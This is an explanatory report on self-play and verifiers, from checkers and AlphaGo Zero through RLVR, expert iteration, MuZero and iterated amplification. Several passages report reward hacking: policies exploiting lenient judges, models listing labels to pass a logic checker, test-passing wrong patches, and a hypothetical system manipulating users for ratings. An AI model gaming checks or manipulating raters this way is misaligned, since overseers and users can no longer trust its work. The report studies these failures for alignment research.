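# Self-play against rule-based verifiers, from AlphaGo Zero to models that set their own reasoning tasks

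## Verifiers, self-play and the supervision each needs

Self-play is training in which an AI system produces its own opponents or tasks and learns from the results. In the systems described here, a fixed program decides who won or which answers were right. It may apply the scoring rules of a board game, run code, or check mathematical proofs. No person looks at the individual games or answers. Board-game programs have learned this way since the 1950s, and the best known is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to learn Go from its rules. Since 2025, researchers have applied the idea to language models, which invent reasoning problems, attempt them and learn from the results of the program's checks.

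Safety researchers care about supervision without human judges because people cannot reliably check work beyond their own ability, and a system trained for human approval can learn to produce work that only looks right. A fixed program has no preferences for the system to exploit, so it matters how much such programs can check and how much they leave for people to decide.

### Policy, reward and distillation

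A **policy** is a function that takes a situation and returns a probability for each available action. For someone learning to park a car, the situation is where the car is, and the actions are ways of moving the wheel and pedals. In this report the policy is a neural network, and for a language model the situation is the text so far and the actions are the possible next words. A **reward** is a number that scores what happened, such as 1 if the car ends up inside the bay without touching anything and 0 if it doesn't.

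In supervised imitation, a learner driver improves the policy by watching an instructor park and practising the same movement in the same situation. This works quickly, but it requires an instructor who can already park, and the learner picks up the instructor's bad habits along with the good ones. In reinforcement learning, nobody demonstrates anything. The learner tries, receives a score, and shifts probability towards the actions that came before high scores. This takes many failed attempts, and a driver who never gets into the bay learns nothing, because every score is zero.

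Distillation is a form of imitation that trains a fast network to reproduce the output of a slower, stronger process. It is like a driver who can park well by stopping every half metre, getting out and thinking through several ways of turning the wheel, and who then practises making the resulting movements in one go. The stronger process is often a bigger model, but it can also be the same network with extra computation, as in AlphaGo Zero.

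### Five kinds of verifier

A **verifier** determines whether an answer or outcome counts as correct during training. When a learner parks a car, the verifier could be a set of sensors around the bay or the instructor's opinion. A rule-based verifier, like the sensors, is a fixed program with no part learned from human judgments. A learned verifier is a model trained to score answers, usually on data that includes human judgments.

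*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the usual argument for rule-based verifiers. A program returns the same score every time using almost no compute, while a learned scorer is an approximation, and the policy can exploit its errors. But rules only work for tasks that a program can check, and open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't one.

"Program or model" is too coarse a division for what follows, though, because programs differ a lot in what they check.

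| Verifier | What it needs | What it can get wrong | Where human judgment enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game rules | A program that generates legal moves, detects the end of the game and names the winner | Very little, apart from bugs in the program | Choosing the game and what counts as winning |
| Code executor | Code that runs and finishes, plus tests or an expected output | Accepts wrong programs that the tests miss; rejects right ones when a test is faulty | Writing the tests, or deciding which kinds of program make useful exercises |
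| Proof checker | A statement and a proof, both in a formal language | Very little about the proof, but a valid proof may establish a statement that nobody meant | Translating the problem into formal language and choosing what to prove |
| Agreement among a model's own answers | Many answers from one model to the same question | Rewards a mistake that most of the answers share | Not in the verdict; only in the questions and in the text the model learned from |
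| Learned or human judge | A trained scorer, or a person's time | Accepts work that looks right; rejects good work in an unfamiliar form | In every verdict, directly or through the training data |

To use agreement as a verifier, trainers ask the model the same question many times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward every attempt that matches it. Researchers call this kind of reward intrinsic because it uses only the model's own output. The method is circular, but it works better than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in language-model training, cite a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority is wrong, most of the other attempts are wrong too, in different ways, so giving them no reward is correct. The method cannot detect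 a mistake that the model makes consistently.

Language models used as judges have a worse record than the table might suggest. Some will approve a response that consists of a single colon. In the tests that Gupta and Joshi collect, Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, approved meaningless symbols and stock openers 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's GPT-4o approved them 14.6% of the time. In a training run against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Learned verifiers can also be too strict. One reward model for mathematics accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones.

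Programs can also accept wrong answers. In 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs for models to fix, an automated attacker given repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was already known to be wrong. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier errs by accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

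### Three questions that "verified" can blur

Calling a training task "verified" can mean that the check is correct, that the task is well posed, or that the task is worth solving. A check is correct if its verdict matches the criterion. A task is well posed if it has an answer and says what its author meant, and it is worth solving if getting better at it helps with anything else. A correct check can be applied to a badly posed task, and a well-posed task with a correct check may still not be worth solving.

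Checks fail more often than the word "rule" suggests. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, and a program that compares strings of characters will mark one of them wrong. An audit in the survey tested four configurations of widely used maths checkers on rewritten versions of correct answers, all mathematically identical to the originals, and the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. How much this hurts depends on the kind of error. Write $\rho^+$ for the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ for the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors fall at random, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

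$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

and theory predicts slower learning for as long as $J$ stays above zero. In one experiment researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves $J = 0.2$. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still climbed from about 5% to 72% on a standard set of maths problems, against 76% with clean rewards. That is remarkably forgiving (though a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%).

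Verifier errors do far more damage when the policy can learn to trigger them than when they are random. When experimenters rigged an arithmetic checker to reward wrong answers that included "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an unrigged checker. Gupta and Joshi caution that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact figures.

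A task can be badly posed even when the check is flawless. Lean, a widely used proof checker, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. Automatic translation from ordinary mathematics into Lean often introduces errors, so Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, used a separate language model, GPT-5 mini, to filter their 5,000 translated problems. They kept 3,323 and dropped the rest, which the model judged impossible to prove because of translation errors.

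A task can also be easier than its author intended. One logic benchmark asks for a general rule, but its checker tested only whether the examples were labelled correctly. Models trained with reinforcement learning began listing the labels one by one instead of giving a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker judged the labels accurately, so it accepted correct lists even though they contained no general rule.

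Some tasks are clearly stated and correctly checked but teach nothing useful. Bailey and colleagues had one model invent Lean problems for another to prove. When they rewarded the inventor only for problems of suitable difficulty, over 80% of its problems came to have long, contrived conclusions of the form "this or that or the other". Lean still checked the proofs correctly, but practice on these problems did little to help with the theorems the researchers wanted proved. To remedy this, they added a language model that scored each invented problem for relevance and clarity, so they relied on a learned judge to assess a problem's worth as well.

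### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a language model on rewards from an automatic check of its final answers. The name comes from Tülu 3, a published recipe for training open language models, and DeepSeek popularized the method with its R1 model. The model receives a question and writes its reasoning and an answer. A program then extracts the answer, checks it against a reference answer or a set of tests, and returns a reward of 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails.

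Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, write the quantity to maximise as

$$J_{\text{RLVR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*) \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(y, y^*)\,]$$

This $J$ is unrelated to the error factor above. $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of questions $x$ with reference answers $y^*$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with parameters $\theta$. The policy produces an answer $y$ to a question drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, and $r$ scores it. The objective is the average score over many such draws. Supervised imitation needs more supervision than RLVR, which leaves the steps to the model. It requires a complete worked solution for every question, from a human expert or a stronger model, so that the learner can copy each step.

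The model usually answers each question several times, and a common method scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model tries a question eight times and gets it right twice. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the update makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Questions that the model gets right only some of the time are therefore valuable, and they have to keep changing as the model improves.

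People's remaining role in RLVR is to choose the questions and provide the reference answers, which are sometimes wrong. By one count in the survey, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, contain errors. Zhao and colleagues add that experts may not be able to write questions as fast as models need them, and that a system that had outgrown human ability might learn little from tasks set by humans. The second concern is hypothetical, but the first is already a practical problem, which self-play addresses by having the system make its own practice material.

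### Checkers and backgammon

Games were the natural place to start because a program that can play one side can play both. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) set two copies of a program against each other at IBM. One copy adjusted the weights in its position-scoring formula after each move, while the other kept its formula fixed. When the adjusting copy won, the other copy adopted its formula. The program could learn to beat its author after 8 to 10 hours of machine play. But Samuel had supplied a list of features that might matter in a position, and had fixed by hand the sign of the most important one, the advantage in pieces. With that sign reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

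More than thirty years later, TD-Gammon replaced the formula with a neural network (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*). The network estimated the likely outcome of each backgammon position and chose moves for both sides. After every move it adjusted its earlier estimates slightly towards the newest one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. Starting from random play and a bare description of the board, it reached a strong intermediate level in 200,000 games, about equal to an earlier program that had learned from experts' recorded games. The version that nearly matched the world's best players also used hand-made features from that earlier program, so the most impressive result relied partly on human knowledge.

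Checkers and backgammon are **closed domains**, meaning that a program can generate the consequences of every action and score every finished attempt. One reason Tesauro gave for using board games was that a computer can easily simulate the board, the legal moves and the final result. Samuel had earlier made definite, known rules a condition for choosing a problem, and he observed that many economically important problems do not meet it.

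## How AlphaGo Zero learns from search and the rules of Go

Go meets Samuel's condition of definite, known rules. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, capture stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. A short program can list the legal moves and count the final score. Judging an unfinished position is much harder. Programmers could write a usable scoring formula for checkers or chess by hand, but nobody managed it for Go, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games. Go programs had to learn from records of games or from self-play.

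DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through self-play. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a larger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learns without human games. It starts from random play and improves by repeating a loop. A neural network suggests moves, a search uses the suggestions to find better moves, and the program plays whole games against itself with the moves the search selects. The network then learns to predict the moves the search selected and the winners of the games, which makes the next search stronger.

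### The network

The network takes a board position $s$ and returns two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The first output, the policy $\mathbf{p}$, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second, $v$, estimates the result for the player about to move, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). A $v$ of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

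The network's input consists only of the stones on the board now and at the seven previous turns, plus the colour of the player to move. The history is needed because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, and the colour because White receives extra points for moving second. AlphaGo Zero drops three things that earlier versions of AlphaGo used: features designed by people, separate networks for moves and values, and rollouts, which are quick games played to the end with a simpler policy to help judge positions.

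### The search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) looks ahead by repeatedly extending the most promising lines of play and counting how often it tries each move. In training, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations before every move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one path down the tree of possible continuations and usually stops long before the end of the game.

For each move $a$ from each position $s$ in the tree, the program stores a prior probability $P(s,a)$ from the network, a visit count $N(s,a)$, and a mean value $Q(s,a)$. A simulation begins at the current position and at each step takes the move with the highest $Q + U$, where

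$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$U$ is an exploration bonus that is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability and shrinks each time the search visits the move. Early simulations therefore mostly follow the network's probabilities, while later ones favor moves that have had high values. The sum in the numerator counts visits to all the moves from that position, so a move's bonus grows slowly while the search tries other moves. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how strongly the search explores.

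When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ become the priors for the moves from that position. The program then carries the value $v$ back up the path it took, adding one visit to each move and updating each $Q$ to the mean of all the values found below that move. The sign of $v$ depends on whose move it was, because a position that is good for Black is bad for White.

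After the last simulation, the visit counts at the current position become the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the program favours the most visited move. Visit counts are more reliable than mean values because a move tried only twice may have a high mean by chance, whereas a move with a thousand visits has kept a high mean while the search examined many replies to it.

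### One position worked through

Suppose only three moves are worth considering in some position. For each move, here are the network's prior, the number of visits after 1,600 simulations, and the bonus $U$, calculated with $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$ for illustration.

| Move | Prior $P$ | Visits $N$ | Bonus $U$ at the end | $\pi$ at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 400 | 0.060 | 0.25 |
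| B | 0.3 | 1,100 | 0.011 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.1 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.06 |

The network gave A the highest prior, but the search ended up visiting B most. When the three moves have equal visits, their bonuses are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, so the search initially favors A. B can only overtake A if simulations through B keep returning better values. The search always visits the move with the highest total $Q + U$ next, and each visit lowers that move's bonus, so the totals are almost equal once the search has settled. B's mean value must therefore be about 0.05 higher than A's. On a scale from −1 to +1, that is only 2.5 percentage points of winning chance, so a small, steady advantage was enough for B to overtake A even though A's prior was twice as high.

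At temperature 1, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is each move's share of the visits. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the counts first, which gives 0.12, 0.88 and 0.01. As the temperature approaches zero, it always plays B. In self-play, AlphaGo Zero uses temperature 1 for the first 30 moves, so that the games differ, and a temperature close to zero after that. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the current position, with a weight of 25%, so that the search may try moves to which the network gives almost no probability.

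Now suppose that the program plays on to the end of the game and the player who was to move in this position wins. The result from that player's point of view is $z = +1$. (It would be −1 for a loss, and Go with these scoring rules has no draws.) The program stores the position together with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $z$, and later trains the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

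The first term is the value loss, which is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$ if the network's estimate was $v = 0.2$. That estimate, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning, could still be correct. A network that correctly gave $v = 0.2$ to many such positions would have an average value loss of 0.96. Single results are noisy, so the network has to learn from a great many of them.

The second term is the policy loss:

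$$-(0.25 \ln 0.6 + 0.6875 \ln 0.3 + 0.0625 \ln 0.1) \approx 1.10$$

The cross-entropy can't fall to zero, because $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ spreads its probability over three moves. Its minimum is about 0.78, reached when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, so training can lower it by at most 0.32 at this position. Each update changes the network's raw score for a move in proportion to $\pi - p$, which is −0.35 for A, +0.39 for B and −0.04 for C. The next time a similar position comes up, B will have a higher prior and the search will reach it sooner.

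The last term penalises large parameters, which discourages the network from memorising chance details of particular games. Its weight $c$ is 0.0001 and is unrelated to $c_{\text{puct}}$.

### Policy improvement and policy evaluation

A policy improvement operator is a procedure that takes a policy and returns a stronger one. MCTS does this when it turns $\mathbf{p}$ into $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Policy evaluation means estimating how well a policy does, and here the program does it by playing games with the search's moves and recording who wins. Alternating the two is a classic method called policy iteration. AlphaGo Zero also distils the search's move probabilities and the results of its games into the network, so that each round of search starts from what earlier rounds found. (Iterated amplification, a proposal for training aligned AI, borrows this alternation.)

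The search can produce better moves than the network it relies on because it applies the network to as many as 1,600 later positions instead of only the current one, and the rules determine exactly what those positions are. A capture that the network misses at the start may be obvious on the board four moves later. Some simulations also reach finished games, which the search scores by the rules instead of estimating the result.

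MCTS also averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with alpha-beta search, the usual method in chess programs, which assumes that each side picks its best move and so can pass the largest evaluation error up to the current position. Errors cancel only if they point in different directions, so if the network overrates a whole family of positions, the average will be too high as well.

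Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues claim that the search usually selects much stronger moves than the policy alone, but it isn't guaranteed to improve the policy in every position. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far, both using search, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The current best player generated 25,000 self-play games per iteration, and the network trained on positions drawn at random from the most recent 500,000 games.

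The training target $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ depends heavily on the network, since most of the values in the search are network estimates, while the target $z$ normally comes from the rules. If $v$ is too high in some kind of position, the search will favour those positions, the program will lose games from them, and training on the results will lower $v$. This correction requires an opponent that can exploit the mistake, but in self-play the opponent has the same network. Some weaknesses can therefore survive, and people later defeated superhuman Go programs by finding them.

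### Where the rules enter and where the network stands in

| Step | From the rules | From the network |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a move to explore | The legal moves | Prior probabilities |
| Following a move in the search | The exact position that results | Nothing |
| Evaluating the end of a simulation | The true result, if the game is over | $v$, if it isn't |
| Ending a self-play game | Two passes in a row, or 722 moves | Resignation when the position looks lost |
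| Setting the training target $z$ | The final score | The loser's identity, after a resignation |

The network's estimate thus replaces scoring by the rules when a simulation stops in an unfinished game and when a player resigns. A wrong estimate within the search does limited harm, because it is one of many and the search examines the position more closely if it looks good. Resignation affects the training data directly, because the program records a win for the other side without scoring the board. To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigns when the values of the current position and its best continuation both fall below a threshold.

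Resigning games early could reinforce the network's mistakes. If the network wrongly rated a certain kind of position as hopeless, the program would resign whenever the position arose, record a loss, and train the network to rate it as hopeless again. To guard against this, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues switch off resignation in 10% of the self-play games and play them to the end. The program measures how often a side that would have resigned in these games could still have won, and automatically adjusts the resignation threshold to keep that share below 5%. So even in a game with perfect rules, a small, controlled share of the training signal comes from the network's own evaluations, which are checked against games scored by the rules.

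### What the researchers supplied

The phrase "without human knowledge" in the paper's title refers to knowledge of how to play well. According to the methods section, the program was given the complete rules, including the legal moves in every position. It was also given a scoring system, a network design matched to the square grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a board doesn't change the game. The program used this symmetry to turn each training position into several, and randomly rotated or reflected positions before evaluating them during search. It also represented the board from the point of view of the player to move, so it didn't have to learn Black's and White's strategies separately.

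To train AlphaGo Zero through self-play, the researchers needed scoring rules that a program could apply to any position. Under Chinese, Japanese or Korean rules, a game has no well-defined score if the players stop before settling the borders of their territories. Human players rarely do that, but a network that has just started from random moves does it constantly. They therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor rules, which give every final board a score, and used Chinese rules for the evaluation matches.

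People also made decisions that aren't on the list. They based the network design on the best image-recognition systems of the time and used an automatic procedure to tune the search settings for the strongest play. None of this gave AlphaGo Zero information about which positions were good. Unlike Samuel's checkers program, it had no list of useful features. It also had no rule against filling in one's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, although all previous programs had excluded such moves.

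### The two training runs

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training. After 72 hours AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol match in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

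Much of AlphaGo Zero's margin over AlphaGo Lee could have come from better engineering, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of dropping human games. The researchers compared network designs by training four networks on the same set of self-play games. Switching to the newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. Using one network for both moves and values added about another 600.

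For the second run, the researchers used a network with twice as many blocks of layers and trained it for 40 days and 29 million games. They then rated it in a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating | Human games in training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | No |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 | No |

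In the last row, the network alone plays its most probable move with no look-ahead. It came within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten a professional champion using search on 176 graphics processors. Distillation had therefore taught the network to reproduce much of the benefit of search in a single pass. Restoring the search still added 2,130 points, so even after 40 days the network had not learned everything the search could find. This is partly because a better network also improves the search, which raises the target the network is trained to match.

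AlphaGo Master had won all 60 online games against leading professionals. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the older hand-made features and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 in a match with two hours per player, close to the 87 wins in 100 that the ratings predict. This is better evidence against starting from human games than the match with AlphaGo Lee, but the hand-made features and rollouts could also have weakened Master.

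Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when calculating AlphaGo's ratings. Without games against outside opponents, self-play bias would have made them unrealistically high, because a program's wins over its own earlier versions overstate its strength.

### A network trained on human games

To compare self-play with imitation, the researchers trained a second network of the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. This network learned faster at first and predicted 54.3% of the moves in professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network from the three-day run. But with search added to both, the self-play network played better within 24 hours of training.

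A player can become much stronger than its accuracy at predicting human moves would suggest, because people don't always play the best move. Although it had never seen a human game, the self-play network also predicted the winners of the professional games better, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network. This comparison doesn't show that human games are useless, because the human-trained network never went on to self-play.

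AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner, and by 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. It rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals have worked out over centuries, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. But it was late to understand ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board, even though human players learn them in their first lessons.

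### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, arrived at essentially the same algorithm independently and named it expert iteration. Their first version, with a policy network only, appeared before the AlphaGo Zero paper but after DeepMind had submitted it. They describe the loop in terms of an apprentice, which is a fast neural network, and an expert, which is a slow tree search:

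1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and recommends moves.
3. A new apprentice learns to imitate the recommendations.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches.

In expert iteration, the expert improves whenever the apprentice does, whereas in ordinary imitation learning the expert is fixed and an apprentice that copies it perfectly has nothing left to learn. The expert's lead over the apprentice limits how much the apprentice can gain in each round, and how much of that lead it captures depends on how well it imitates the expert.

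Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, in which each player tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges on a board of hexagons. They first trained a network to imitate plain MCTS, which had no network to guide it. The network played about as well as the search it imitated, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When they used the network to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. The guided search was about half as fast, but using the extra time to double the number of plain simulations would have given a win rate of only 56%.

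They also compared training the apprentice to imitate only the move that the search chose with training it to imitate the whole distribution of visits, like AlphaGo Zero's $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on the distribution was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are about equally good, the search splits its visits between them, so the apprentice loses little by preferring either and can concentrate on positions where the choice matters.

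In full training, expert iteration produced stronger networks faster than REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts the policy from wins and losses without search. Later in the run, the apprentice networks comfortably beat the experts that had trained them earlier. The finished program was tested against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009. It won 75.3% of games when each program used 10,000 simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex used ten times as many.

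The result is limited to games on a 9 × 9 board, smaller than tournament boards, and a newer version of MoHex that the team couldn't obtain was about 250 Elo points stronger on an 11 × 11 board. The team claims only to be competitive with the best programs. The work is still valuable support for the loop itself, because it involved a different game and team and used about one hundred-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's training computation. The loop also worked without the 55% test for new networks, which the team didn't find necessary and didn't have enough computation to run.

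### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind next removed most of what was specific to Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which uses the same algorithm and network architecture for all three games and trains a separate network for each. AlphaZero estimates the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) allow draws. It does not use symmetry, because pawns only move forwards. It also drops the 55% test, so one network updates continually and always plays against its own latest version.

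In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero from the short training run. In chess, it examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. Training took far more computing power, with 5,000 of Google's chips generating the games. People also made another small decision about the rules, listed in the earlier paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, to count chess and shogi games that went on too long as draws.

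AlphaZero still needed the rules throughout its search. MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules in the search with a learned model. One part of its network turns the current board into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning. Another part takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third predicts move probabilities and a value from the hidden state. The search looks ahead through hidden states without generating the boards they might correspond to.

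In MuZero, a learned model replaces the rules that AlphaZero's search used to produce the next position, limit moves to legal ones, and recognise the end of the game. MuZero's search can therefore include illegal moves or continue past the end of a game, and MuZero learns from experience that illegal moves never occur and that nothing changes after the end. Outside the search, the real game program still serves as an external verifier. It lists the legal moves in the current position, carries out the chosen one, and reports who won. Training makes the model's predictions match those results.

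With this arrangement MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, search with the learned model surprisingly continued to match search with the true rules even when the program searched for 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. MuZero also set records across 57 Atari video games, for which it had no simulator to search with. The benefit of look-ahead in Atari levelled off at around 100 simulations, which the authors suggest may be because the learned model was less accurate than in Go.

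## AlphaGo Zero as a model for iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought AlphaGo Zero's loop could be a pattern for training AI systems that stay aligned, meaning that they keep trying to do what people want as they become more capable. He described the idea in an October 2017 post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which he reposted on the AI Alignment Forum in January 2019. His scheme, iterated amplification, combines many calls to a weak model into a better answer and then trains the model to give that answer directly. AlphaGo Zero was a working example of the same two steps. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described AlphaGo Zero's network as trained by "Paul-Christiano-style capability amplification".

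### The argument

Christiano starts from the problem that nobody knows how to write a reinforcement learning reward that captures everything people care about. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a system rewarded for its users' reported satisfaction. Such a system might keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

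AlphaGo Zero, Christiano argues, works differently. It takes a policy improvement operator and converges towards a fixed point of it. Write $X_n$ for the model after $n$ rounds and $\text{Amplify}(X_n)$ for the slower, stronger process built from it. Each round trains the next model to match that process, so

$$X_{n+1} \approx \text{Amplify}(X_n)$$

and a fixed point is a model $X^*$ for which $X^* = \text{Amplify}(X^*)$. In Go, this would be a network whose move probabilities already equal the search's visit counts, so that searching changes nothing. AlphaGo Zero was still far from that after 40 days, when search added 2,130 Elo points to the network alone, so "towards" is the right word. If the premise holds, the choice of operator largely determines where training ends up, and a designer who can't write down a good reward might still be able to find a good operator.

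The next premise is that if the first model is aligned, and each round makes the model stronger without making it less aligned, then every later model is aligned too, however strong it becomes. This argument is inductive, so it fails if even one round makes the model less aligned.

Christiano then considers which operators would qualify, and rules out MCTS aimed at a simple goal in the real world. A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked how he knew. Another, Ofer, answered that MCTS maximizes whatever function it is given, and that strong enough optimization of an imperfect function leads away from what people wanted.

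Christiano's candidate is "think longer". A well-meaning person who answers in a hurry will often give a better answer after an hour's thought, and may also better understand what the other person was asking for. Christiano suggests that a model that starts close enough to being aligned, and in some sense "wants" to be, may likewise become both smarter and more aligned if it can think for longer. He offers no evidence for this in the post and calls designing such an operator a tractable research problem. AlphaGo Zero supports his claim that the loop can produce great strength, but his claim about alignment was still a conjecture.

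### How the parts correspond

Christiano and colleagues tested a version in which thinking longer means splitting a question into subquestions. They write $H$ for the human expert who splits the question and $X$ for the model.

| Part of the loop | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | The network, which returns move probabilities and a value | The weak model $X$, which answers a question directly |
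| Slow, stronger process | MCTS, which applies the network to many later positions | $H$ splits the question, copies of $X$ answer the parts, and $H$ combines the answers |
| Distillation | The network learns to predict the search's visit counts and the winner | $X$ learns to predict the combined answer |
| Why repeating helps | A better network guides a better search | A better $X$ gives $H$ better answers to work with |
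| Source of the goal | The rules of Go | The way $H$ splits questions and combines answers |

The correspondence is close in every row except the last.

### One question worked through

One task in the 2018 paper is simple enough to do by hand. It can be pictured as 64 lockers, each containing a slip with a locker number on it, with no number used twice. One question is which locker you reach if you start at locker 3 and follow 13 slips. If the trail runs 3, 17, 40, 9, 58, 22, 31, 5, 46, 12, 63, 28, 50, 7, the answer is 7.

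$X$ receives the contents of all the lockers as input. $H$ never sees them all and can only open one locker at a time or put a question to $X$. $H$'s method is to halve the number of steps, and 13 is 6 + 6 + 1:

1. $H$ asks $X$ where six steps from locker 3 lead, and $X$ answers 31.
2. $H$ asks another copy of $X$ where six steps from locker 31 lead, and it answers 50.
3. $H$ opens locker 50, finds the number 7, and gives 7 as the answer.
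4. $X$ trains on the question "13 steps from locker 3" with the answer 7. It doesn't see the subquestions.

$X$ could answer the six-step questions because it had learned from $H$'s answers to them, which $H$ built from three-step questions. $H$ can answer those alone by opening three lockers. Once $X$ is good at 13-step questions, $H$ can use it to answer 27-step ones. Each round adds one level of splitting on top of the earlier ones, until $X$ approximates what Christiano and colleagues call an exponentially large team of copies of $H$. If every question had three parts, ten levels would represent 59,049 separate pieces of work.

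$X$ learns to answer in a single pass and doesn't have to imitate the team's method. It may use a shortcut that looks nothing like halving. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's network learns the move that the search selected without learning to search.

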